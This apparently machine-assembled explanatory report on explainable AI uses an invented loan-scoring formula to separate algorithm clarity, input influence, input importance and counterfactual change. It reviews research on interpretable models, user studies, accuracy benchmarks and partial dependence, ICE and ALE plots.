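# Four questions an explanation of a model's output can answer: how the algorithm works, which inputs influence it, how much each matters, and what would change the result

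## What are the four questions, and how do they differ?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to people. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) traces the term to the expert systems of about half a century ago and attributes its revival to machine learning, whose models are often too large for anyone to read. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models when making decisions about individuals, who often ask why a decision went as it did. They may want to know how the model works, which facts about them influenced the decision, how much each fact mattered, or what would have had to be different to change the result. An explanation can fully answer one of these questions without helping with the others.

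### A loan model with four inputs

A small invented case makes the differences easier to see. A lender scores loan applications with a model, meaning the trained function that turns information into an output. (The learning procedure that produced the function from past data is a separate thing.) Each piece of information the model receives is an input, which much of the literature calls a feature. This model has four: income and savings, both in thousands, whether the applicant has defaulted on a past loan, and whether somebody has agreed to guarantee the new one. From these it computes a number, the score:

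score = 0.5 × income + 2 × savings − 15 (if there is a past default) + 8 (if there is a guarantor and no past default)

The lender approves a loan at 30 or more. That yes or no is the decision.

| | Applicant | Baseline applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 |
| Savings (thousands) | 2 | 5 |
| Past default | yes | no |
| Guarantor | no | yes |
| Score | 20 + 4 − 15 = 9 | 25 + 10 + 8 = 43 |
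| Decision | refusal | approval |

The applicant scores 9 and does not get the loan. The right-hand column holds the baseline, the reference case that an explanation compares with the case being explained. The baseline could be an average applicant or a typical successful one, and the choice can change the explanation.

The score can change without changing the decision. If the baseline applicant lost the guarantor, the score would fall from 43 to 35, but the lender would still approve the loan. A guarantor adds points only for an applicant without a default. Without that condition, the model would be a plain weighted sum, and a reader could get most of the answers directly from the weights, which is seldom possible with machine-learning models.

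An explanation of this one refusal is local, while an explanation of the model's behaviour over all applicants is global. Anyone who has the formula can work out either by hand. For an opaque model, such as a large neural network, people usually use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training without simplifying the model. Most post-hoc methods are approximations, as Liao and Varshney point out, so they can leave out corner cases or misdescribe what the model computes.

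Four questions about the refusal now have a definite meaning:

- How did the model get from these four facts to a score of 9, and can a person follow the steps? (algorithm clarity)
- If one of the four facts had been different, would the score have responded, and in which direction? (input influence)
- How much of the gap between this applicant's 9 and the baseline's 43 belongs to each fact? (input importance)
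- What change to the facts, preferably the smallest, would have brought the score up to 30? (counterfactual change)

The four questions have different kinds of answers. For algorithm clarity, the answer is a procedure that someone can follow. For input influence, it is a direction for each input, and for input importance, it is a quantity for each input. For counterfactual change, it is a hypothetical applicant who resembles the real one but gets the loan.

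The answers also depend on different things. A counterfactual change depends on the threshold. If the lender had set it at 5, this applicant would already have the loan and nothing would need to change, though the score would still be 9. Importance depends on the baseline when it divides up a gap, as it does here. Influence on the score depends on neither the threshold nor the baseline. How clear the algorithm is depends on the reader, because an applicant may not understand a formula that a loan officer follows easily.

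All four questions are about the model, not the applicant's real prospects. Examining the lender's formula can show that extra savings raise the score, but not whether people with savings are more likely to repay.

### "Influence" and "importance"

Authors use "influence" and "importance" inconsistently. The Shapley value, for example, is a method from cooperative game theory that divides an output among the inputs, and is best known through a version called SHAP. Liao and Varshney call the resulting numbers feature importance, as does *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, call the same kind of number feature influence when presenting it to the staff of a children's intensive care unit. Guidance from Britain's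 data protection regulator, in the ICO's *Annexe 3*, recommends a measure of "variable importance" to understand the "relative influence" of features. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021) treats a variable's influence as a set of scores for necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is roughly how likely the decision would have been to go the other way without a given value, and sufficiency is roughly how likely that value is to bring the decision about.

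In *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, Främling (2023) argues that confusing importance with influence does damage. He takes his definitions from decision theory. In a weighted sum, an input's importance is its weight. Its influence is that weight multiplied by the difference between the input's value and the average value, so influence exists only relative to a baseline. He illustrates this with a student's average grade. Suppose a course carries a tenth of the credits, and a student gets 80 percent in it where the class average is 70. The course's importance is 0.1, and its influence on this student's average is 0.1 × 10, or one percentage point upwards. For a student who got exactly 70, the course's influence is zero, but its importance is still 0.1.

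The distinction is sound, but Främling's labels are nearly the opposite of the ones used here. From here on, input influence means whether the output responds when an input changes, and in which direction. Input importance means how much of an output, or of a model's accuracy, a method credits to an input relative to the others. An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input, that divides an output among the inputs. This report treats it as an answer about importance, whatever its inventors call it, so Främling's "influence" falls under importance.

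Even when the word is fixed, importance can refer to more than one quantity. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) observe that people use the term for one prediction or a whole dataset, and for the model or the causal relations that may lie behind the data. They tried to write axioms connecting these uses and found that certain essential properties cannot hold together in one framework. Two importance scores for the same input may therefore disagree without either being wrong.

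### Where the four questions come from

This fourfold division combines several older lists and doesn't seem to come from any single work. Other divisions are defensible. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Speith, 2022) examines the existing schemes and concludes that relying on any one of them may not be enough.

The oldest relevant list of question types comes from Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who in 2009 were studying context-aware applications, programs that respond to a user's situation. According to *Questioning the AI* (2020), they gathered questions from the public about imagined scenarios and sorted them into types, including why, why not, how and what if. Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Why these Explanations?*, applied these types to machine learning. A "why" explanation typically shows the rules that fired or an attribution. A "what if" explanation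 lets the user set the inputs and watch the output. A "why not" explanation contrasts the actual outcome with the one the user expected, and it overlaps with "how to", which tells the user what to alter. They knew of no attribution-based explanation that served people who wanted to predict or control what a system would do, which supports keeping importance separate from counterfactual change.

*Questioning the AI* turned this approach into a question bank for machine learning. By Liao and Varshney's account, the bank drew on interviews with 20 designers about 16 applications and holds more than 50 questions in nine categories. "How" corresponds to algorithm clarity, "why" mostly to input importance, "what if" to input influence, and "how to be that" to counterfactual change. The fit is good, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the research began with a survey of existing XAI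 techniques, and the questions were written to suit them. The bank's categories, and probably the four questions here, therefore partly reflect what the methods could already do.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, draws a similar set of questions from what American law requires of human decision-makers who must explain themselves. It concludes that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently (or different-looking cases the same). Its example for the second question is race in college admissions, where a decision-maker may hold information that has both proper and improper uses. Because having the information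 proves little, one needs to ask whether it changed the decision.

"Main factors" is another name for input importance. The question about changing a factor combines two questions that this report separates, because an input can change a score without changing the decision, as the baseline applicant's guarantor does. Doshi-Velez and colleagues deliberately leave out algorithm clarity. They exclude the sense of "explain" in which someone explains how to bake a cake by giving general rules, without referring to a particular cake.

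The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, suggests in its rationale for *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* that those who explain an outcome may provide the main factors, the determinant factors, the data, logic or algorithm behind it, or the reason similar-looking circumstances led to a different outcome. These are all optional, and the same text says that transparency does not generally extend to disclosing source code. Whether anyone has a legal right to an explanation is a separate question.

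Other papers each distinguish two of the four questions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) separates how an algorithm works from what would change its result. It notes that earlier explanations had usually tried to convey an algorithm's internal state or logic, which in a modern model may involve millions of interconnected variables. It proposes instead that a bank could, for example, tell an applicant in a letter that their income was £30,000 and that it would have made the loan if their income had been £45,000. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes "why" explanations, which identify the key factors behind a decision, from "why not" explanations, which describe how to change it. *FLEX* (2025) notes that counterfactuals alone do not show which inputs matter most, and presents a method for extracting importance from them.

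### What the four leave out

The most obvious omission is explanation by similar cases, which appears in both the legal list and the OECD's. A lender could show a refused applicant a similar earlier applicant whom it also refused, or one whom it accepted. Lim and colleagues classify such explanations as a separate type, "when", and experiments by Reuben Binns and by Jakob Schoeffer have compared several styles of explanation by testing them on people. Similar cases can reveal inconsistency, which matters a lot to someone who suspects unfair treatment. But they require records of other people, while answering the four questions requires only the model, the applicant's details and at most a reference point.

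The four questions also don't cover how the model was developed, such as why it subtracts 15 points for a default rather than 5. For a model trained on real loans, that answer would lie in the training data and the learning procedure, and even a perfect account of the formula would not contain it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the field for concentrating on model outputs and neglecting these earlier stages. Its own bank of 112 questions extends to the data, the set-up of the analysis and the quality of the model. The four questions also exclude how often the model is wrong and how confident it is about this applicant.

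### How to test an explanation

Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. A letter that attributed the refusal to the applicant's postcode would be unfaithful, because the model never receives a postcode. Stability means that a small change in the input barely changes the explanation, so an applicant with an income of 40.1 instead of 40 should get nearly the same one. Usefulness is whether the explanation lets its recipient do what they wanted it for. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* studies usefulness. Its main research question is whether people affected by a prediction can use SHAP or a counterfactual to answer practical questions, such as how a change in blood pressure would change a predicted medical outcome.

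An explanation can pass one test and fail another. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) note that a detailed explanation may be accurate but inaccessible to its audience, while a short one may be easy to understand but incomplete. They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A lender that wrongly rejects a reliable borrower can still describe exactly how its formula produced the refusal. Stability and fidelity can conflict too. Two applicants who score 29.9 and 30.1 are almost identical, but only one needs a change to get the loan, so faithful counterfactual explanations for them must differ sharply.

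Researchers do not yet measure these properties well. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,459 papers on the evaluation of explanations and kept the 362 that proposed a new measure or a variant of an existing one. They found more than 400 measures and sorted them into 41 groups. The median group has five publications, and eight groups have only one. Eighteen groups aim to measure fidelity directly and three more do so in part. The reviewers interpret this variety as a sign that there is no generally accepted way to quantify fidelity. Few of the measures come with a threshold for judging whether a result is good.

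Popularity is not much of a guide either. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a supposedly correct answer. In many of these studies, that answer comes from people who marked what they themselves would have relied on. The model may have relied on something else, in which case a false but sensible-looking explanation scores higher than a faithful one. Dembinsky and colleagues see a different problem with counterfactual methods, many of which search for the closest alternative case and are then scored on how close it is.

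All 41 groups consist of measures that a computer can calculate without human participants. The review deliberately excluded studies with participants, although it still describes them as the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help people. The number of groups is therefore little evidence of how useful explanations are.

Fidelity is hard to check largely because researchers rarely know what a large model is really doing. A small group of 12 publications in the review avoids this problem by testing explanation methods on models whose workings are already known. The loan model allows the same kind of test, because anyone can compare a claim about the refusal with the formula. A method that fails this easy test has a serious problem, but one that passes may still fail on a model with millions of parameters.

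## How clear is the algorithm itself?

The loan formula fits on one line, and anyone who can multiply can use it to check the refusal. Most machine-learning models can't be checked this way. People also disagree about which models count as clear, partly because they mean different things by "clear".

### Three meanings of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that authors kept declaring their models interpretable without defining the term. He separated three properties that a transparent model might have:

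- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets, such as weights) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

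The loan formula is simulatable, because the applicant's score of 9 can be worked out in a few steps of arithmetic. It is also decomposable, because each part has a simple explanation. An extra thousand of income adds half a point, an extra thousand of savings adds two points, and a past default subtracts as many points as 30,000 of income would add. The guarantor's points come with a condition that can be explained in one sentence.

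Algorithmic transparency concerns how the weights were chosen. If the lender had used linear regression, a standard method that minimizes squared error, it could normally prove that training leads to one solution. Lipton notes that there is no such guarantee for deep learning, and that humans have none of the three properties.

A decomposable model can seem clearer than it is, because each weight depends on which other inputs the model includes. In one of Lipton's examples, a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Likewise, the loan formula's two points per thousand of savings describe the contribution of savings alongside the other three inputs. If the lender dropped income and refitted the weights, the weight on savings would probably change, since people with high incomes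 tend to save more.

Lipton used "algorithmic transparency" for understanding the learning procedure, but *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses it for understanding how the model produces its output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's three properties as nested, so that any simulatable model also has the other two. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, because someone could run a short formula by hand without knowing what its inputs stand for or how its weights were found.

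### The same decisions from 500 trees

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with 500 decision trees that together reach the same decision as the formula for every applicant. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is below 43, with a number at the end of each path. In boosted trees, a popular method for data in tables, the software builds the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. An applicant's score is the sum of the numbers they reach in the 500 trees.

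If each path has five questions, checking the refusal takes 2,500 comparisons and 499 additions. A patient person might finish in a working day, probably with mistakes, so the model is no longer simulatable in practice.

The model is also less decomposable, although each question still makes sense by itself. Income now affects the score through hundreds of separate questions, many of which depend on earlier answers. The number at the end of a path in tree 317 means little except as a correction to the previous 316 trees. The rule about guarantors and defaults still holds, but it isn't written anywhere in the model, so a loan officer who wanted to know whether a guarantor helps would have to run different applicants through the model and compare their scores.

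A single tree can also be hard to understand. Lipton observes that a tree's total size may grow much faster than the length of one path through it, so an applicant might easily follow their own path even if nobody could understand the whole tree. He concludes that no type of model is inherently clear, and that a very deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

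### Models built to be clear

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make serious decisions should use models that need no separate explanation. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. This is a good argument against simplified copies of a whole model, but a weaker one against partial statements, which can be true without describing the whole model. For example, "with 11,000 more in savings you would have had the loan" is exactly right for the applicant who scored 9.

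The oldest clear models are point scorecards, which predate machine learning. Rudin traces them to a 1928 system for predicting parole violations, and doctors have devised hundreds. A scorecard is a weighted sum with few terms and whole-number weights. Rudin reproduces one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Four of its five items add a point, such as being 18 to 24 at release, and the fifth, being 40 or older, subtracts one. The reader adds the points and looks up the total in a table, where 0 means a risk of 26.9 percent and 2 means 73.1 percent.

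An algorithm called RiskSLIM produced that scorecard from data. It searches for whole-number weights between −10 and 10 that predict past cases well, with a penalty for each nonzero weight. Rudin reports that rounding the weights of an ordinary regression, though easier, tends to lose accuracy. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand before using the algorithm.

Rule lists and short decision trees consist of conditions instead of points. The reader of a rule list goes down it and stops at the first rule that applies. Rudin's example, again about rearrest, predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, then for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. The algorithm behind it, CORELS, looks for the list that minimizes

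share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The person fitting the model chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule is kept only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older tree-growing methods add one condition at a time and prune afterwards, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS can prove that no better list exists under its criterion, which took less than a minute on the Florida data behind this example.

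Generalized additive models allow more flexibility. They replace each weight with a curve:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(savings) + f₃(default) + f₄(guarantor)

To read such a model, a person finds the applicant's income on the income curve, notes the points there, does the same for the other inputs, and adds up the points. The curve can show that income stops helping above a certain level, which a single weight cannot. *FlagGAM* (2026) lists several ways to fit the curves. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds them from boosted trees, while Neural Additive Models use a small neural network for each input. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that outputs all the curves for a new dataset in one pass.

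A purely additive model could not reproduce the loan formula exactly, because it would have to give a guarantor the same number of points whether or not the applicant had defaulted. Some versions therefore add a few terms for pairs of inputs, such as guarantor and default. Readers need a two-way table or chart for each pair, rather than a curve, so a model with many pairs becomes as hard to read as the trees.

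### Why publishing the code is not enough

Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are secret from those that are too complicated for anyone to understand. Publishing a model solves only the first problem. Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest. Judging by its documentation, she thinks it would be understandable if its owner released it. The lender's 500 trees are the second kind of black box. Even if the lender posted every question and number online, applicants would not understand how the model works.

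"Code" can also mean either the program that trains a model or the trained weights. The training program may be a few lines long and contain none of the numbers that determine a particular decision. The weights do contain those numbers, but a list of a million weights doesn't show what each one does. Working that out for a neural network is a separate research field.

Publishing a model lets outsiders run it, search it for forbidden inputs and check for data entry errors. These errors are a practical concern with COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1 percent of entries, over half the forms will contain a mistake (with 130 independent entries, about 73 percent would). With a three-line rule list, a defendant could find such a mistake without a computer.

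### How researchers measure clarity

The easiest way to measure an algorithm's clarity is to count its rules, terms, tree leaves or arithmetic steps. Counts work reasonably well within one family of models, where a list of five rules is usually easier to follow than a list of fifty. They mean much less between families, because nobody knows how many rules are as hard to follow as one curve. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, use sparsity and tree size as proxies for clarity but decline to compare the clarity of different kinds of model.

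The alternative is to give people a model and see what they can do with it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that no standard test exists. Its survey tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable changes.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran one of the larger tests of this kind. They recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed responses from the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. Everyone saw a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network, in random order. The inputs had no real-world meaning, so nobody could rely on background knowledge. The tree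 appeared as a diagram, and the other two as worksheets that broke the calculation into simple steps.

Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one case. They then predicted the answer after a small change to one input, this time without blanks for redoing the calculation. Guessing would be right half the time on each task.

| Model | Ran the model correctly | Predicted the result after a change | Got both right |
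|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The neural network's 54 percent is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, even though participants had every weight in front of them. This directly shows that published weights may not help. More than a third of participants could not run logistic regression correctly with a worksheet, although textbooks treat it as an example of a clear algorithm.

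Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each calculation required. People took longer when there were more operations for all three models, and some spent over half an hour on the neural network. Errors clearly rose with the count only for decision trees, possibly because the counts for the other two models varied less. People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which required more than 100 operations, but no other model required that many, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of model type. Earlier experiments by Isaac Lage and colleagues, with 900 people and sets of rules, found that complexity slowed people down without significantly affecting their accuracy.

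### Does a clear model help people catch its mistakes?

Being able to run a model is seldom the final goal. A loan officer who understands the model's formula should also notice when it gives a silly answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

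In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups had a model and the fifth had none. Each model used either two or eight inputs, and was either clear, with its weights displayed, or a black box. All participants saw the same apartments, and the models' rounded predictions were the same for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. The clear two-input model had a simple formula: $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

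People who saw the clear two-input model were significantly better than the other groups at guessing what their model would predict. The clear eight-input model was harder to guess than any other, even the black boxes. On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-input model no more closely than the eight-input black box, although most would have done better by accepting its predictions.

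The test of whether people correct the formula's mistakes used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula's price for its 726 square feet is $1,516,000, which is far too high because the formula adds value for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people with a black box.

The second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth, which had 800 people and used only the two-input model, but it disappeared again when people were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the displayed weights overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment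 itself. The fourth experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

The participants were laypeople working quickly on one kind of problem, so the result may not carry over to a trained loan officer. The researchers benefited from the model's clarity in a way the participants did not. They could see from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment it would misprice. Clarity may be more useful to someone with time to audit a model than to someone using it case by case.

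### Does clarity cost accuracy?

Rudin says that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables like the lender's whose columns have a natural meaning, once somebody has prepared the inputs properly. For such data, at least, she calls the common assumption that a lender must choose between a model it can understand and one that predicts well a myth. She notes that a well-known chart from DARPA, the American defense research agency, which shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, has no units and no data behind it.

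Rudin's evidence comes from particular cases. The three-rule list for rearrest was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County in Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, while understanding the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by more than that. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model matched the black boxes and won a prize. These cases show that clarity doesn't always reduce accuracy, but they can't show how often it does, because Rudin chose them from projects she knew, several of them her own.

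Rudin also offers a general reason to expect clear models to do well. A finite dataset is not enough to determine one best model, so many different models, which she calls the Rashomon set, may come close to the best accuracy. If this set is large and varied, a simple model can probably approximate some of its members well enough to be accurate too. She suspects that the set is often large, because very different algorithms frequently score alike on the same data. This is a reason to look for a clear model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. It also depends on how much accuracy a person will give up and still count a model as close to the best.

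The best contrary evidence comes from *TabArena*, a broad benchmark. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 they judged to be realistic prediction problems, and compared 16 kinds of model on them. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven. After tuning, linear models scored 882, the additive EBM 1236, and the boosted-tree models LightGBM and CatBoost 1450 and 1475. At those ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about four datasets in five.

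The test was fair to the EBM, since its developers supplied the tuning ranges and some of its training runs exceeded the time limit. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM as about as accurate as random forests, another tree-based method, and XGBoost, a third kind of boosted trees. In this benchmark, the EBM beat random forests (1150) but was well behind XGBoost (1409).

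Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size. Erickson and colleagues also calculated how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was. On average it was 15.0 percent lower than the EBM's and 7.8 percent lower than CatBoost's. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | CatBoost | A tabular foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit trouble, "Give Me Some Credit" (higher is better) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
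| Credit card default (higher is better) | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes (higher is better) | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| Diamond prices (lower is better) | 1,142.9 | 613.7 | 520.7 | 535.4 |
| Noise from an airfoil (lower is better) | 4.750 | 1.955 | 1.327 | 1.112 |

The first three rows give the probability that the model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one. The last two give the typical size of an error. On the two credit datasets the EBM trails CatBoost by 0.002, which few lenders would notice, and on diabetes it is slightly ahead. On diamonds CatBoost's error is 15 percent lower than the EBM's, and on airfoil noise it is 32 percent lower. A likely reason is that the inputs combine in ways that separate curves cannot express, a weakness of additive models that *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) also points out. The Rashomon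 argument's premise that different methods score alike also fails on the airfoil data.

The table's last column shows newer competitors called tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance that can make predictions for a new table without further training. They did especially well on small datasets in TabArena. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, but its comparison excludes additive models. A clear model that matched the boosted trees of 2018 may therefore no longer match the best available method, even if the difference on the credit data is still tiny.

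In a larger 2026 benchmark, Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but they included no black boxes, so the results don't settle the dispute. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually performed best at predicting numbers, but no method led consistently at predicting a yes or no, as in lending. Methods that aim for very small models took much longer to train.

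Rudin can reasonably reply to TabArena that her claim is about models built by people who study the data and improve the inputs as they go. Erickson and colleagues took each dataset as it was, and they acknowledge that better inputs could change the ranking. The linear model's poor results also count less against scorecards, which usually split inputs such as age into bands and so can roughly follow a curve. But people can prepare better inputs for boosted trees too, and nobody has shown on a broad set of problems that better inputs close the gap.

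For lending, the evidence favors Rudin, since an additive model is probably almost as accurate as a black box. The evidence does not support her claim for tabular data in general. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an equally accurate clear model exists. She also proposes a weaker rule, that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how well clear models do on the same task. The weaker rule fits the evidence better, because the difference in accuracy varies so much between datasets that a lender can only measure it by fitting both kinds of model.

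## Which inputs influence the output?

A person can test an input's influence by setting it to another value, leaving the others alone and seeing whether the output changes. For the refused applicant, the formula gives the answers directly:

| Change to this applicant | New score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from 40 to 41 | 9.5 | +0.5 |
| Savings rise from 2 to 3 | 11 | +2 |
| The past default disappears | 24 | +15 |
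| A guarantor signs | 9 | 0 |

An input can influence the scores of many applicants but have no influence in a particular case. Here, the guarantor adds nothing because of the past default. An input can also gain influence when another input changes. Without the default, this applicant would score 24, and a guarantor would raise the score to 32.

None of the four changes in the table reverses the refusal, so a test of influence should use the score instead of the decision where possible.

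### Intervention and correlation

Setting an input to a new value is an intervention. Comparing applicants who already differ shows only a correlation, which can give a different number. Suppose each extra thousand of income tends to come with an extra hundred of savings. In the lender's records, scores would then rise by 0.7 for every extra thousand of income, but the influence of income would still be 0.5, with the other 0.2 coming from savings. Scores could also rise with age if older applicants had saved more, even though the model never receives anyone's age.

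Anyone with access to a model can test an input's influence by changing it and running the model again. Intervening in applicants' lives is much harder, and a model learned from ordinary records is a poor substitute for doing so. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) point out that such a model will not reflect causes in the world unless the analysis adjusts for confounders, variables that affect both an input and the outcome. They think analysts can rarely do this fully.

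### From one change to a whole curve

Changing one input at a time works on any model, but the result depends on the size of the change. If the 500 trees replaced the lender's formula, raising income from 40 to 41 would change the score only if at least one tree had a question that separates those two incomes. Raising it from 40 to 60 would probably change the answers to many questions. So when one small change has no effect, that is weak evidence that the input has no influence.

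Running the model at many values of one input gives a curve that also shows the shape of the response, such as a rise that levels off. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed drawing one curve for each case in the data, with that case's other inputs fixed. They called these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Their average is the partial dependence curve, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001.

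Averaging does no harm when all the curves have the same shape. Under the loan formula, every applicant's income curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.5, and the lines differ only in height. But the response to a guarantor is 8 points for applicants without a past default and zero for those with one. If a quarter of applicants have a past default, the average response is 6 points, which is wrong for every applicant.

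An average can even hide an influence completely. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome's slope against one input was −5 in about half the cases and +5 in the rest, depending on another input. When they fitted boosted trees to the data, the partial dependence curve for the first input was nearly flat, as if that input hardly mattered, while its ICE curves clearly rose or fell.

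Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version of this in a model of house prices in Boston neighborhoods. On average, the age of the homes made little difference to the predicted price. In the individual curves, age appeared to raise the prediction where homes had many rooms and lower it where they had few. Hundreds of curves at different heights are hard to read, so the researchers also shifted them to start from a common point and plotted their slopes separately.

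### When inputs are correlated

Both kinds of curve require running the model on made-up cases. To find the partial dependence at an income of 200, the software gives that income to every applicant, including those with no savings. The loan formula still gives sensible scores for these cases, because it adds half a point per thousand of income for everyone. A flexible model may give unreasonable ones. The 500 trees agree with the formula for every real applicant, but their output could be far from the formula's for combinations that no applicant has.

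*DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) gives a small example of how this distorts the average. A model has two inputs between 0 and 1, which are always equal in the data. Its output is 1 − x₁ − x₂ when the inputs add up to 1 or less, and 0 otherwise. In real cases, a small increase in x₁ lowers the output by the same amount when both inputs are below 0.5, and has no effect when both are above 0.5, because the output stays at 0.

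| Method | Change in the curve from x₁ = 0 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Marginal plot | −1 | 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | −0.5 | 0 |

The partial dependence curve is (1 − x₁)²/2, so it keeps falling above 0.5, where the output doesn't respond to x₁ in any real case. It falls there because the calculation pairs x₁ = 0.75 with values such as x₂ = 0.1, which never occur together but do make the output respond to x₁. A marginal plot avoids such combinations by averaging the output over real cases near each value of x₁. But x₂ rises with x₁ in those cases, so the plot attributes the influence of both inputs to x₁ and falls twice as fast as it should, the same mistake as crediting income with 0.7 points.

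Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems. The method comes from Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, and has four steps:

1. Divide the input's range into narrow intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For every case in an interval, run the model with the input at the top of the interval and again with it at the bottom, keeping the case's other inputs as they are. Subtract the second output from the first.
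3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

Suppose one interval covers incomes from 35 to 45. The refused applicant would score 11.5 at the top and 6.5 at the bottom, a difference of 5. Savings and the default are the same in both runs, so they cancel out. The software never has to score this applicant with an income of 200.

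Apley tested ALE on data from a known function, x₁ + x₂², with two strongly correlated inputs. A decision tree fitted to 200 cases was badly wrong in the regions without data, so its partial dependence curves were wrong too, while the ALE curves stayed close to the truth. In 50 repetitions with neural networks, the ALE curves were accurate every time, and many of the partial dependence curves were of little use. ALE also takes less computation, because it needs two runs of the model per case, whereas a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50.

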